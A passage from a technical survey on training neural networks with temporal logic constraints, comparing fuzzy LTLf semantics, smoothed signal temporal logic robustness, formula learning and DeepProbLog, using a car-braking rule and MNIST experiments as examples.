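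The Product value differs from the exact probability, 0.814, because Product multiplies the truth values of the three implications as if they were independent, although all three depend on whether the car brakes in frame 3.

### Which frames receive a gradient

During training, the network learns from the derivative of the formula's value with respect to each number in the trace. For the running example, these are:

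| Input | Gödel | Product | Łukasiewicz |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, frame 1 | 0 | −0.174 | 0 |
| a, frame 2 | 0 | −0.168 | 0 |
| a, frame 3 | 0 | −0.249 | 0 |
| b, frame 1 | 0 | 0.155 | 0 |
| b, frame 2 | 0 | 0.223 | 0 |
| b, frame 3 | 1 | 0.686 | 0 |

Under Gödel semantics, G returns the smallest truth value of the implication, which is the 0.7 in frame 1. That 0.7 is the larger of 0.2 and F b, and F b takes the largest value of b, which occurs in frame 3. Only b in frame 3 therefore receives a gradient. The values of a in frames 2 and 3 could be anything between 0 and 1 without changing the result.

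van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen (2020), in *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators*, studied the same connectives for formulas without time. They call a function single-passing if at most one of its inputs has a non-zero derivative, and they prove that any composition of single-passing functions is single-passing too. Under Gödel, a longer video or a more complicated formula therefore still trains the network on one number at a time.

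Under Łukasiewicz semantics, the sums inside the three implications are 1.2, 1.9 and 1.5, and the connective caps each at 1. A small change to any input leaves all three sums above 1, so every derivative is zero. If the label for this video is 0 because the car never braked, the computed value of 1.0 has the largest possible error, but the network receives no correction.

Under Product, every input has a non-zero derivative. The derivative for b in frame 3 is the largest because this value affects all three implications. The implications in frames 1, 2 and 3 contribute 0.464, 0.056 and 0.166, for a total of 0.686. The derivatives for a are negative, so training can also raise the formula's value by lowering the module's confidence that a pedestrian is present.

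This second route can dominate. In a semi-supervised experiment with Product, van Krieken and colleagues found that only 8% of the gradient on implications went to the "then" part, and the rest went towards making the "if" part less true. They expect this imbalance because most objects do not meet the condition of a typical rule. For example, most objects are not ravens, so they do not meet the condition of "all ravens are black". The same is true of a rule about pedestrians when the video contains few of them.

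### A different definition of implication

Fuzzy logicians often define implication differently, as the residuum, which is the largest z for which x ⊗ z ≤ y. For Product, the residuum is 1 if x ≤ y and y/x otherwise, and Kogkalidis's software library uses this version.

In the running example, F b is larger than a in every frame (0.811 against 0.8 in the first), so the residuum makes each implication, and therefore the whole formula, exactly 1. Every derivative is then zero, even though "and" and "or" are still those of Product. Van Krieken and colleagues point out that a residuum has no gradient whenever x ≤ y, which covers at least half of all inputs. A specification therefore needs to include the choice of implication as well as the t-norm.

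### Laws of LTLf that fail

Many formulas that are equivalent in LTLf no longer have the same value. The table lists some common laws and the semantics that preserve them. The formula φ W ψ ("weak until") is true if φ U ψ is true or if φ holds to the end of the trace.

| Law | Gödel | Product | Łukasiewicz |
|---|---|---|---|
| ¬(φ ∧ ψ) = ¬φ ∨ ¬ψ | yes | yes | yes |
| G φ = ¬F¬φ | yes | yes | yes |
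| φ ∧ φ = φ | yes | no | no |
| G G φ = G φ | yes | no | no |
| φ ∧ (ψ ∨ χ) = (φ ∧ ψ) ∨ (φ ∧ χ) | yes | no | no |
| φ W ψ = (φ U ψ) ∨ G φ | yes | no | no |
| φ ∨ ¬φ = true | no | no | yes |

No t-norm preserves all the laws of classical logic. The minimum, or Gödel t-norm, is the only one for which φ ∧ φ always equals φ, but in Gödel logic φ ∨ ¬φ has the value 0.5 instead of 1 when φ has the value 0.5.

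Andreoni and colleagues prove the failure for weak until with a trace of two frames, a = (0.5, 0.4) and b = (0.6, 0.7). Weak until has the same recursion as "until", except that the value after the last frame is 1. Under Product, this gives:

- a W b in frame 2: 0.7 ⊕ 0.4 = 0.82
- a W b in frame 1: 0.6 ⊕ (0.5 · 0.82) = 0.764

The other side of the law combines a U b, which is 0.6 ⊕ (0.5 · 0.7) = 0.74, with G a, which is 0.5 · 0.4 = 0.2. The result is 0.74 ⊕ 0.2 = 0.792. The two sides are 1 and 0.8 under Łukasiewicz semantics, and both are 0.6 under Gödel semantics.

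The cause is distributivity. Moving from one side to the other requires splitting "φ now, and (ψ or χ) later" into two cases, each with its own copy of "φ now". The repetition doesn't change the value under Gödel, but under Product the two copies are combined as if they were independent evidence. The same duplication affects "until". If a program scores each frame in which b might first end the wait and joins the scores with "or", a U b in the running example has the value 0.354 under Product, whereas the recursion gives 0.351.

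The gap is small in these examples, but engineers write the formulas both ways. The DECLARE pattern "precedence", which forbids B before A has occurred, is ¬B W A, and Andreoni and colleagues write it as (¬B U A) ∨ G¬B in their experiments. Repeating a rule can have a larger effect. If a specification includes the braking rule twice by mistake, its value under Product falls from 0.781 to 0.610, so the duplicate acts like a heavier weight on the rule.

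### Selection, saturation and decay

Kogkalidis classifies the ways the learning signal fails. Gödel logic has the problem of selection, in which one number receives the whole gradient. Łukasiewicz logic has the problem of saturation, in which the connectives cut values off at 0 or 1 and the gradient disappears. Product logic has neither problem in the running example, but on longer traces it has the problem of decay. The derivative of x₁ · x₂ · … · xₙ with respect to one factor is the product of all the others, which approaches zero as n grows unless the factors are very close to 1.

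Choosing another t-norm does not avoid these problems. By a classification theorem, every continuous t-norm is made up of pieces that behave like these three. The argument starts from the values for which x ⊗ x = x. If every value has this property, the t-norm is the minimum, which selects. Otherwise, there are intervals in which only the endpoints have it. Two values from different intervals still combine by the minimum. Within an interval, after rescaling it to run from 0 to 1, the t-norm has the form

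x ⊗ y = g⁻¹(g(x) + g(y))

where g is a continuous, strictly decreasing function with g(1) = 0. We can think of g(x) as the cost of falling short of complete truth, so that "and" adds up the costs. The remaining question is what complete falsehood costs, and g(0) can only be finite or infinite:

- If g(0) is finite, a few imperfect values can use up the whole budget. The result is then exactly 0 and stays there, which is saturation. Łukasiewicz has g(x) = 1 − x and a budget of 1.
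- If g(0) is infinite, the budget never runs out. The result keeps shrinking without reaching 0, which is decay. Product has g(x) = −log x.

So there can be no fourth kind. Kogkalidis also tested seven families of t-norms with an adjustable parameter. The Yager, Schweizer–Sklar and Sugeno–Weber families saturate, and the Frank, Hamacher, Aczél–Alsina and Dombi families decay.

The theorem does not cover discontinuous t-norms, but the two that van Krieken and colleagues examined are no better. The drastic product has zero derivatives almost everywhere. The nilpotent minimum passes a gradient to at most one input, and with n inputs it does so for only 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ of the possible input values.

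The theorem is about the values of a t-norm, but gradients also depend on the scale on which a program represents those values. For example, the logarithm of a product is a sum, log x₁ + … + log xₙ, whose derivative with respect to xᵢ is 1/xᵢ regardless of the other factors. Signal temporal logic uses an unbounded scale, on which log-sum-exp and mellowmax give every frame some of the gradient.

Binary cross-entropy, the usual loss function, also helps against decay. Andreoni and colleagues train with it. For a sequence that satisfies the formula, the loss is −log v, where v is the formula's value. If the outermost operator is G, the logarithm cancels the decay across frames, but it does not cancel decay from a nested operator, such as an F inside the G. The program must also add the logarithms of the frame values instead of multiplying the values first, since 300 frames at 0.7 give a product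 of about 3 × 10⁻⁴⁷, which single-precision arithmetic rounds to zero.

### "Always" depends on the length of the video

Suppose the perception module gives an atom the value 0.99 in every frame of a 300-frame video (12 seconds at 25 frames per second). Under Product, "always" has the value 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049. With the usual threshold of 0.5, the verdict changes from "satisfied" to "violated" at frame 69, less than three seconds in. To stay above 0.5 for all 300 frames, the module would need to give the atom about 0.998 in every frame.

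Łukasiewicz is even stricter, because each frame subtracts 0.01 and the value reaches 0 at frame 100. Under Gödel, the value stays at 0.99 for any number of frames. The Dombi t-norm with parameter 1 decays more slowly than Łukasiewicz and gives 0.248 for the same 300 frames.

"Eventually" has the opposite problem. If the module gives "the car brakes" a value of 0.01 in each frame, F b has the value 0.951 over 300 frames under Product and 1 under Łukasiewicz. The formula would count as satisfied although no frame shows any sign of braking.

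Whether this is a flaw depends on what the numbers represent. If each frame had an independent 1% chance of violating the rule, a 300-frame video would comply only 4.9% of the time. But neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so a module that scores one frame slightly low usually scores the next one low for the same reason. Product semantics counts this one source of uncertainty 300 times, while Gödel semantics takes the minimum score, which counts it once but ignores the scores of all other frames.

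The generalised mean that Logic Tensor Networks use for "for all" does not depend on length either, since the mean of 300 values of 0.99 is 0.99. The theorem does not apply to it because it is not a t-norm. Kogkalidis notes of means in general that an average of averages is not the average of the whole, so a program cannot compute a mean by repeatedly combining two values.

### The three semantics in training

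van Krieken and colleagues compared the connectives on MNIST, with labels for only 1% of the images. The network also had to follow rules about pairs of images, such as "if x is a zero and y shows the same digit, then y is a zero". Without any rules, its accuracy was 95.2%. With them it was 96.5% under Product, 95.3% under Gödel and 94.9% under Łukasiewicz, so only Product gave a clear improvement. Replacing the Product implication with its residuum reduced the accuracy to 94.8%. The Product runs with the ordinary implication gave the rules ten times as much weight in the loss as the Gödel and Łukasiewicz runs did, which may account for part of the difference.

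Those gaps are small because the labelled images already taught the network most of what it needed. Andreoni and colleagues removed this support and trained only on labels for whole sequences. The formulas came from eight DECLARE templates, in two sets:

| Set | Template | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Response | G(A → F B) |
| 1 | Not succession | G(A → ¬F B) |
| 1 | Chain succession | G(A → X B) |
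| 1 | Not chain succession | G(A → ¬X B) |
| 2 | Precedence | (¬B U A) ∨ G¬B |
| 2 | Chain precedence | G(X B → A) |
| 2 | Responded existence | F A → F B |
| 2 | Not co-existence | F A → ¬F B |

Each specification joined one to four templates from the same set with "and". Every template added two image classes, so the number of classes rose from two to eight. A sequence had 2 to 10 time steps with three images at each step, taken from either MNIST or Fashion-MNIST. Each setting had 1,000 sequences, of which 800 were for training, and the researchers repeated every run ten times. The averages over both sets and both image collections, in per cent, were:

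| Measure | Semantics | 2 classes | 4 classes | 6 classes | 8 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image accuracy | Product | 99.9 | 97.7 | 93.3 | 89.2 |
| | Łukasiewicz | 94.9 | 64.0 | 49.2 | 37.6 |
| | Gödel | 99.9 | 62.2 | 32.1 | 19.9 |
| Sequence accuracy | Product | 99.9 | 98.9 | 97.0 | 96.0 |
| | Łukasiewicz | 96.6 | 90.6 | 89.3 | 87.7 |
| | Gödel | 99.9 | 90.0 | 88.6 | 86.2 |

With eight classes, random guessing would identify 12.5% of the images, so the Gödel networks had learned very little about how to recognize them. The cause is probably selection, since only one of the 18 images in an average sequence received a gradient. For Łukasiewicz, Andreoni and colleagues cite a result by van Krieken and colleagues that a repeated "and" over n values has a non-zero gradient on only 1/n! of the possible inputs, or one in 3.6 million for ten time steps. This fraction applies to random values,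 which a trained network does not produce, but an untrained network rarely produces the values close to 1 that Łukasiewicz needs.

Results under Gödel and Łukasiewicz also varied widely between runs. With four classes, some runs came close to perfect accuracy while many others stopped far below it. An example from van Krieken and colleagues shows how this can happen under Gödel. The formula is (a ∨ b) ∧ (¬a ∨ c), and training starts from a = 0.4, b = 0.2 and c = 0.1. Training raises a until it passes 0.5. The formula's value then equals that of ¬a, so training lowers a again. Because c receives no gradient, training never reaches the solution in which a and c are both true. From random starting values, training found a solution in only 88.8% of attempts.

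The sequence accuracies of 86% and 88% are high for such poor image accuracy, probably because the labels are unbalanced. For most of these templates, nearly all long random sequences share the same label. A recurrent network and a Transformer that had no access to the formula reached between 82.5% and 90.6% with eight classes. In a second experiment, Andreoni and colleagues chose formulas that kept the labels roughly balanced. With eight classes, the Gödel networks then classified only 50% to 57% of sequences correctly, little better than chance.

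Given these results, the choice of t-norm probably caused much of the fall in the earlier T-ILR experiment, where image accuracy dropped to 49.5% with four atoms. The researchers attributed the fall to the growing number of possible traces. But T-ILR uses Gödel semantics, and its accuracy in the new experiments exactly matched that of the new Gödel version. With the same number of traces, the product version still reached 97.7% image accuracy with four classes.

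The second experiment used MNIST sequences with fixed lengths between 20 and 200 steps. Under Product, image accuracy was 97.7% to 98.1% with four classes and 95.5% to 96.1% with eight. Under Łukasiewicz, it was 73% to 93% with four classes but about 14.5% with eight, at every length. The starting values may explain the low accuracy with eight classes. An untrained network gives each of the eight classes a value of about 0.125, so each precedence rule also has a value of about 0.125 if A and B are single atoms. The specification joins these rules in pairs with "and", which Łukasiewicz computes as the sum of the two values minus 1, or 0 if the result is negative. Since 0.125 + 0.125 − 1 is negative, the formula's value is 0 and training has no gradient to start from.

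With 200 steps and eight classes, a pass through the training data takes 1.57 seconds with Product and 0.47 with Gödel, but the gain in accuracy is worth the extra time. All the semantics used the same training settings, taken from an earlier benchmark without searching for better ones, so careful tuning might narrow the accuracy gap.

Product's accuracy is stable at 200 steps because handwritten digits are easy to recognise, so a trained network can give values much closer to 1 than the 0.99 per frame that produced 0.049 for "always". At 0.9999 per frame, "always" over 300 frames is still 0.97. Real video contains blurred, distant and half-hidden pedestrians, and a well-calibrated perception module will often give them values well below 0.99.

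## Signal temporal logic and margins of satisfaction

When a network outputs positions, speeds or distances, signal temporal logic (STL) can measure by how much the output meets a requirement in physical units such as metres, whereas a fuzzy truth value such as 0.7 has no unit. Oded Maler and Dejan Nickovic introduced STL in 2004.

### Syntax and robustness

An STL formula describes a signal, which is a sequence of real-valued states with a time attached to each. Its atoms have the form μ(x) > c, where μ is a function that turns the state into one number and c is a threshold. The grammar is otherwise close to that of LTLf, except that the temporal operators have time bounds:

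φ ::= true | μ(x) > c | ¬φ | φ ∧ φ | φ U[a,b] φ

The bounds count from the current moment, so F[0,2] φ means that φ holds at some point in the next two seconds. An operator without bounds covers the rest of the signal. "Whenever a pedestrian is on the crossing, the car brakes within two seconds" becomes G(a → F[0,2] b) at any frame rate. Software often counts time steps instead of seconds, as *STLCG++* (Kapoor, Mizuta and colleagues, 2025) does. At 25 frames a second, the two-second bound is then [0,50].

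The robustness ρ of a formula is a signed number, positive if the signal satisfies the formula and negative if it violates it. Leung, Aréchiga and Pavone (2020), in *Backpropagation through Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, define it recursively:

- ρ(μ(x) > c, t) = μ(xₜ) − c
- ρ(¬φ, t) = −ρ(φ, t)
- ρ(φ ∧ ψ, t) = min(ρ(φ, t), ρ(ψ, t)), with the maximum for "or"
- ρ(G[a,b] φ, t) = the minimum of ρ(φ, t′) for t′ from t + a to t + b
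- ρ(F[a,b] φ, t) = the maximum of ρ(φ, t′) over the same interval
- ρ(φ U[a,b] ψ, t) = the maximum, over the same t′, of min(ρ(ψ, t′), the minimum of ρ(φ, τ) for τ from t to t′)

Suppose the gap to the car in front must always be above 10 m, and the measured gaps in three frames are 14, 11 and 12 m. The atom "gap > 10 m" has robustness 4, 1 and 2 m in those frames. "Always" takes the minimum, so the requirement has robustness 1 m. The true gaps would still satisfy the requirement if each measurement were too large by less than 1 m.

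Definitions differ in three details. In the "until" above, φ must still hold when ψ becomes true, whereas in LTLf it may stop just before. "The car moves until it stands still" is therefore satisfiable in LTLf but not under the definition above. *TLINet* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2024) counts a robustness of exactly zero as a violation, while *SparseMax-∂STL* (Damera, Matheu and colleagues, 2026) counts it as satisfaction. Definitions also differ in how they handle a time window that runs past the end of the recording. Leung and colleagues fill the missing steps by repeating the last value, while Damera and colleagues evaluate an operator only where its whole window fits within the recording.

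### Physical signals and classifier scores

STL suits networks that output physical quantities, because its atoms can be computed from those outputs by arithmetic, with no symbol grounding to learn. This can hold even when the network's input is video. *Vision-TL-Action* (2026) generates trajectories from visual observations and an STL formula, and its atoms are functions of the system's state rather than the pixels.

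But a formula that mixes quantities has no single unit. Suppose the car must brake at more than 2 m/s² within one second whenever the gap is below 12 m. With one frame per second, the gaps are again 14, 11 and 12 m, and the decelerations are 0, 1 and 3 m/s². The implication has robustness 2 in frame 1, because the gap is 2 m too large for the rule to apply. It has robustness 1 in frames 2 and 3, because the car brakes 1 m/s² harder than it must in frame 3. The whole formula therefore has robustness 1, and the gradient goes to the deceleration in frame 3. If the engineer records deceleration in cm/s² instead, the braking margin becomes 100, the formula's robustness becomes 2, and the gradient moves to the gap in frame 1. The sign is the same, but training would change a different output. Engineers therefore need to scale the atoms before combining them.

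A classifier's scores have no physical unit. In the running example, we can turn each score into an atom such as "the score for b exceeds 0.5". The formula G(a → F b) then has robustness 0.2, which is its Gödel value of 0.7 minus 0.5. Robustness equals the Gödel value minus 0.5 for every formula, because both semantics use minimum and maximum, and subtracting 0.5 turns the fuzzy negation 1 − x into a change of sign.

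So for a classifier, exact STL robustness adds only time bounds to Gödel semantics. The margin of 0.2 also doesn't measure how much the scene would have to change before the car broke the rule. If we express the same scores as log-odds, with the threshold at 0, the margin becomes 0.85.

### Smoothing the minimum and maximum

Exact robustness has the same selection problem as Gödel semantics. In the first gap example, only the 11 m in frame 2 would receive a gradient. Leung and colleagues add that a single noisy point can determine the robustness of a whole signal. Most training methods therefore replace the maximum of x₁, …, xₙ by a smooth function, often log-sum-exp:

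(1/β) · ln(e^(βx₁) + … + e^(βxₙ))

Negating every input and the result gives the minimum. The function approaches the exact maximum as β grows. For the gaps at β = 1, the smoothed "always" is 0.65 m instead of the exact 1 m, and frames 1, 2 and 3 receive 3.5%, 70.5% and 25.9% of the gradient. The effect of β depends on the unit, so β = 1 for metres is equivalent to β = 0.01 for centimetres.

As Kogkalidis points out, these shares always sum to one and none of them is zero, so the gradient neither vanishes nor settles on one frame. But the value of "always" now depends on the length of the video, as it does under Product semantics. If a signal satisfies an atom with margin 0.2 in each of T frames, log-sum-exp gives

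0.2 − ln(T)/β

At β = 10 this is 0.005 for seven frames, −0.008 for eight and −0.37 for 300. From the eighth frame on, the formula counts as violated although every frame satisfies it. "Eventually" has the reverse fault. An atom that misses its threshold by 0.2 in every frame counts as eventually true after eight frames.

For "always" over a single atom, the error is on the cautious side. But "until" contains a maximum as well as minimums, so log-sum-exp can make a violation look like satisfaction. Damera and colleagues give the example of a robot arm that must stay out of a zone until it has picked up a part. Suppose the arm enters the zone by 0.1 at one moment, then waits, and could pick up the part at any of 100 later moments. Because the arm entered the zone before all 100 moments, each has the value −0.1. Log-sum-exp adds ln(100)/10 = 0.46 for these ties and returns about +0.36 if all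 the other margins are large.

Leung and colleagues also offer the softmax average, a weighted mean in which larger values have exponentially larger weights. Li and colleagues show that it too can reverse a verdict. For "eventually" over margins of 0.1, −0.1, −1 and −2, the exact robustness is 0.1, but the softmax average at β = 1 is −0.246. Kogkalidis found a second fault, that raising an input can lower the result. At β = 1, the softmax average of 1 and −5 is 0.99, but that of 1 and −1 is only 0.76, because raising the second value also raises its weight.

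### Mellowmax and short violations

Kogkalidis proposes mellowmax, which replaces the sum inside log-sum-exp by a mean. For "always", this gives

−(1/β) · ln((e^(−βx₁) + … + e^(−βxₙ))/n)

If every frame has margin 0.2, mellowmax returns 0.2 for a video of any length. Its gradient is the same as that of log-sum-exp, because for a fixed number of frames n the two functions differ only by a constant, ln(n)/β. In an audit of 16 sets of operators, mellowmax is the only one whose verdict doesn't depend on duration, whose gradient reaches every frame, and whose value never falls when an input rises.

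An operator whose value doesn't depend on duration can still give the wrong verdict, as a second test shows. Suppose that 299 frames satisfy the atom by 1.0 and one frame violates it by 0.1. The table compares the operators on both tests. Its figures are calculated from the formulas, not reported by Kogkalidis or Damera and colleagues.

| Version of "always" | 300 frames at +0.2 | 299 frames at +1.0, one at −0.1 |
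|---|---|---|
| Exact minimum | +0.20 | −0.10 |
| Log-sum-exp, β = 10 | −0.37 | −0.10 |
| Mellowmax, β = 10 | +0.20 | +0.47 |
| Softmax average, β = 10 | +0.20 | −0.09 |
| Sparsemax, γ = 0.2 | +0.10 | −0.10 |

Mellowmax gives a margin of 0.47, well above zero, for a video that breaks the rule. With the other frames at +1.0, a single frame would have to violate the atom by more than 0.57 to make the margin negative. If each violation were only 0.1, 111 of the 300 frames would have to violate the atom. The choice is therefore between false alarms on long videos with log-sum-exp and missed short violations with mellowmax. For a rule such as "never hit a pedestrian", a missed violation is much worse than a false alarm.

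The violating frame receives 99.5% of the gradient under both operators, but whether the network learns from it depends on the loss. A common loss, max(0, −ρ), is zero whenever the robustness is positive, so with mellowmax the network in this example would receive no correction. A loss that keeps decreasing as robustness rises, or one that requires a margin above 0.47, avoids this. Whichever operator is used for training, the final verdict should use the exact minimum and maximum, which take little compute.

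In sparsemax, the newest of these proposals and the last row of the table, Damera and colleagues replace the maximum by the largest value of p₁x₁ + … + pₙxₙ − (γ/2)(p₁² + … + pₙ²), where the weights p are non-negative and sum to one, and then shift the result by a constant. Reversing the signs gives the smoothed minimum. Each smoothed value lies below the exact one by at most γ/2, regardless of the number of frames, so a positive result always means that the signal satisfies the formula, including for nested formulas and "until". Log-sum-exp could also pass both tests with β at about 57, but the β it needs rises with the length of the video.

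Sparsemax also has drawbacks. A video with a true margin below γ/2 may count as a violation, and every frame whose value is more than a certain distance from the extreme value has a gradient of exactly zero. In the second test, only the violating frame receives a gradient, as under Gödel semantics, although frames with nearly equal values would share it.

Damera and colleagues tested the operators by optimising trajectories without a neural network. For a wheeled robot, the optimiser returned a trajectory that violated the specification when the constraint used log-sum-exp, but satisfied it with the required margin when the constraint used sparsemax. They also simulated a seven-joint arm working beside a person. As they lengthened the arm's task from 10 to 80 seconds, the share of the gradient on the violating samples fell from 0.22 to 0.04 with a corrected log-sum-exp that never overestimates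 robustness, but stayed at 1 with sparsemax. They claim faster progress only for first-order optimisers. Neural networks are usually trained with optimisers of this type, so the advantage may carry over, but they did not train a network.

### Training a network through a formula

Much of the work on training with STL builds on the method of Leung and colleagues, which turns a formula into a computation graph with one node for each operator. For F G(φ ∧ ψ), the signal passes through the atoms φ and ψ, then through "and", "always" and "eventually". Each node outputs its robustness at every time step, because the operator above it may need all the values. For "always" and "eventually", the program moves backwards through the signal one step at a time, as in fuzzy LTLf. The amount of computation grows linearly with the length of the signal for these two operators, and at most quadratically for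 "until". Every step is an ordinary tensor operation, so a deep learning library can pass gradients from the robustness back to the network that produced the signal.

The training loss is L₀ + γ · max(0, −ρ), where L₀ is the usual loss for the task and γ is now a weight on violations. Leung and colleagues tried it on three small networks:

- A single-layer network fitted a noisy curve that should stay between 0.48 and 0.52 from time 1 to 2.75. The data broke this rule, and so did the network trained without the formula. With the formula and γ = 2, the fitted curve obeyed it.
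- A recurrent network read 10 time steps of a signal and predicted the next 10. The formula required the signal to settle between 0.4 and 0.6 at some later time, beyond anything in the training data. The researchers ran the network further into the future and applied the formula there. With γ = 0.1, it still predicted the next 10 steps successfully and also settled in the right range.
- A variational autoencoder, a network that generates new examples resembling its training data, had to reproduce three types of trajectory. Each setting of its internal code came with a formula that named the value at which the trajectory should end. With γ = 4 it generated all three types, and without the formula it did not.

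These demonstrations are presented with plots, without measured success rates. Leung and colleagues acknowledge that the autoencoder might have found all three types without the formula if it had trained for longer.

Graphics processors are fastest when they do many calculations at once, so moving through a signal one step at a time is slow on them. In 2025, Kapoor and colleagues avoided this with software that copies the signal into a two-dimensional array with one column for each starting time, masks the entries outside the time window, and takes the maximum or minimum of every column at once. Transformers mask their inputs in a similar way. This method uses more memory because the array grows with the square of the signal's length. A smooth version of the mask makes the time bounds differentiable, so gradient descent can adjust the 2 in F[0,2], which the earlier method could not do. For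 deep learning, they describe a common practice of starting with a low sharpness and raising it during training, so that many frames receive a gradient early on and the robustness is nearly exact at the end.

*Bridging Perception and Planning* (2025) uses such a loss to train a planner end to end, from perception to trajectory, with smoothed robustness at a sharpness of 300. If the smoothing is log-sum-exp, the smoothed robustness of an "always" over 300 steps is off by at most 0.02. The planner accepts only formulas without nested temporal operators, because the full language made the gradients unstable. This excludes G(a → F[0,2] b) as written, because F is inside G. An engineer would have to expand the rule into a separate condition for every time step.

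*TGPO* (2025) applies reinforcement learning to STL tasks and includes two simpler methods as baselines. In the first, a network chooses an action at each step, a differentiable model of the environment computes the next state, and the gradient of the smoothed robustness flows back through the whole sequence. In the second, a recurrent network encodes the history and receives the robustness only as a reward at the end. The second method took much longer than the other baselines, although using a reward does not in itself require a differentiable environment. In *GradSTL*, Chevallier, Smola and colleagues (2025) report that a network learned to satisfy a given STL constraint using a loss whose correctness they had proved by machine.

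### Learning the formula from data

So far the engineer has supplied the formula. Gradient descent can also search for one, given signals with the labels "desired" and "undesired". Li and colleagues built TLINet for this task. It is a network whose layers correspond to the parts of a formula:

- Predicate modules learn the atoms, including their thresholds.
- Temporal modules choose between "always" and "eventually" and learn the time bounds.
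- Boolean modules choose between "and" and "or" and decide which subformulas to include.

During training, TLINet treats the choices as probabilities, and extra terms in the loss push them towards 0 or 1 and favour short formulas. After training, an engineer can translate the parameters into an ordinary STL formula. TLINet does not learn the "until" operator. For the temporal operators, it uses a modified softmax average that rescales the inputs first, which keeps the sign of the result correct under a stated condition on its parameters. For the margins 0.1, −0.1, −1 and −2, it returns 0.076, whereas the plain softmax average gives −0.246.

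One test used 2,000 simulated ship tracks of 60 time steps, half of them normal and half suspicious. A normal ship passes between a peninsula and an island and reaches the port. Li and colleagues trained TLINet at three sizes and compared it with earlier methods:

| Method | Misclassified | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| TLINet, three sizes | 0% | 27, 103 and 129 |
| Boosted decision trees | 1.0% | 1,996 |
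| Decision tree | 1.95% | 140 |
| Directed acyclic graph | 8.85% | 996 |
| Recurrent network, no formula | 0% | 19 |

The smallest TLINet learned F[55,60](x < 25.89) ∧ G[0,16](y > 23.77). Li and colleagues interpret it as "the vessel eventually reaches the port and never reaches the island". That is a stronger claim than the formula, whose "always" condition (G) covers only the first 17 of the 60 steps. The largest TLINet learned a similar formula in which "always" covers only steps 11 to 14. Both formulas separate these two groups of tracks perfectly, but a ship that turned towards the island at step 30 could satisfy either one.

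A second test required nested operators. The signals were waves with a period of either 20 or 40 steps, and TLINet separated them without error in each of five runs on different parts of the data. When the researchers added noise, the average error was 0.9%. TLINet learned different but correct descriptions of the faster wave in different runs. In one run it learned G[0,31] F[8,20](y < −0.08), which means roughly that the wave keeps dipping below zero, and in another it learned that the wave keeps rising above zero.

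In *Differentiable Inference of Temporal Logic Formulas*, Fronda and Abbas (2022) found that very different formulas can fit the same data. Their recurrent network learned formulas about the past, so they reversed the signals in time to compare it with methods that learn formulas about the future. When the network used phone sensor data to distinguish moving people from people at rest, it learned a different formula at each length from two to six symbols, and every formula classified the data without error. For the speed of a simulated train, it learned a limit of 39.8 m/s, while an older search method had learned 34.3 m/s, and both misclassified 3% of the runs. Fronda and Abbas conclude that such formulas are weak explanations because the data give no reason to prefer one over another.

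Their results were also much worse on harder data. A two-symbol formula for telling normal heart rhythms from atrial fibrillation misclassified about 10% of recordings, but longer formulas misclassified 47% or more. One of these used heart-rate limits of −25 and 571 beats a minute. For real and artificially shifted car trajectories, the error was 50% at every length except two, where it was 30%. Longer formulas can express everything shorter ones can, so the failure comes from the search getting stuck in poor solutions.

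Later work adds statistical guarantees or avoids the search over formulas. *Conformal Prediction for Signal Temporal Logic Inference* (2025) combines formula learning with conformal prediction, a method for attaching error rates to predictions. *From High-Level Communication Requirements to KPIs via Conformal Signal Temporal Logic Learning* (2026) applies the same combination to communication networks, with TLINet as the learner. In *Bridging Logic and Learning* (2025), Candussio, Saveri and colleagues represent formulas as vectors, placing formulas with similar meanings close together, and train a Transformer to turn the vectors back into formulas. The Transformer produced valid formulas after one pass through the training data and captured their meaning after about ten. A program could therefore optimise the vector and decode it into a formula at the end.

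## DeepProbLog and probability over possible worlds

DeepProbLog (Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues, 2018) adds neural networks to ProbLog, a probabilistic logic programming language. It calculates the probability that a formula is true by taking every way the uncertain facts could turn out and adding up the probabilities of the cases where the formula holds.

### Facts, rules and possible worlds

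A ProbLog program consists of facts with probabilities and rules that derive further statements from them. Manhaeve and colleagues use this example:

```
0.1::burglary.
0.2::earthquake.
0.5::hears_alarm(mary).
0.4::hears_alarm(john).

alarm :- burglary.
alarm :- earthquake.
calls(X) :- alarm, hears_alarm(X).
```

The symbol ":-" means "if", a comma means "and", and a capital letter is a variable. Two rules with the same left-hand side act as an "or", so either a burglary or an earthquake sets off the alarm. The four facts are independent.

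A possible world makes each fact either true or false, and the rules then settle everything else. Four facts give 16 worlds. In one of them there is a burglary, no earthquake, and only Mary hears the alarm. Its probability is 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.024, and in it the rules make "alarm" and "calls(mary)" true. The probability of a query q is

P(q) = Σ P(w), over all worlds w in which q is true

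Computing this sum is called weighted model counting. Whether John hears the alarm doesn't affect whether Mary calls, which leaves eight combinations of the other three facts. Mary calls in three of them, with probabilities 0.09 (earthquake only), 0.04 (burglary only) and 0.01 (both), so P(calls(mary)) = 0.14.

ProbLog also has annotated disjunctions for choices with several outcomes. The line "0.4::earthquake(none); 0.4::earthquake(mild); 0.2::earthquake(severe)." makes exactly one of the three true in each world.

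### The neural predicate

In ProbLog, the programmer writes the probabilities into the program or learns them as fixed numbers. In DeepProbLog, a neural network can supply them for each new input. The following line applies a network to an image X and uses its ten softmax outputs as the probabilities that X shows 0, 1, and so on up to 9:

```
nn(m_digit, [X], Y, [0,...,9]) :: digit(X,Y).
```

The ten labels are mutually exclusive. For a statement that is either true or false, a neural fact uses a single output between 0 and 1. The driving example uses one neural fact for each atom in each frame.

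The standard test of DeepProbLog is addition. The network is trained on pairs of digit images labelled only with their sum. Suppose it gives the first image a probability of 0.8 of being "0" and 0.1 of being "1", and the second 0.2 and 0.6. The sum can be 1 in two ways, so its probability is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.5. Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2019), in the extended paper on the language, compared DeepProbLog with a convolutional network that had to learn addition as well as the digits. With 30,000 training pairs, DeepProbLog predicted 97.2% of the sums correctly and the convolutional network 93.5%. With 300 pairs, their accuracies were 67.2% and 23.6%, although DeepProbLog's varied widely between runs. The digit network also worked without further training in a program for adding two-digit numbers, with 93.4% accuracy.

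### The braking rule as a program

DeepProbLog has no G or F, but a program can define them with the frame number as an argument:

```
nn(pedestrian_net, [T]) :: a(T).
nn(braking_net, [T]) :: b(T).

frame(1). frame(2). frame(3).
next(1,2). next(2,3).

eventually_b(T) :- b(T).
eventually_b(T) :- next(T,U), eventually_b(U).

violated :- frame(T), a(T), \+ eventually_b(T).
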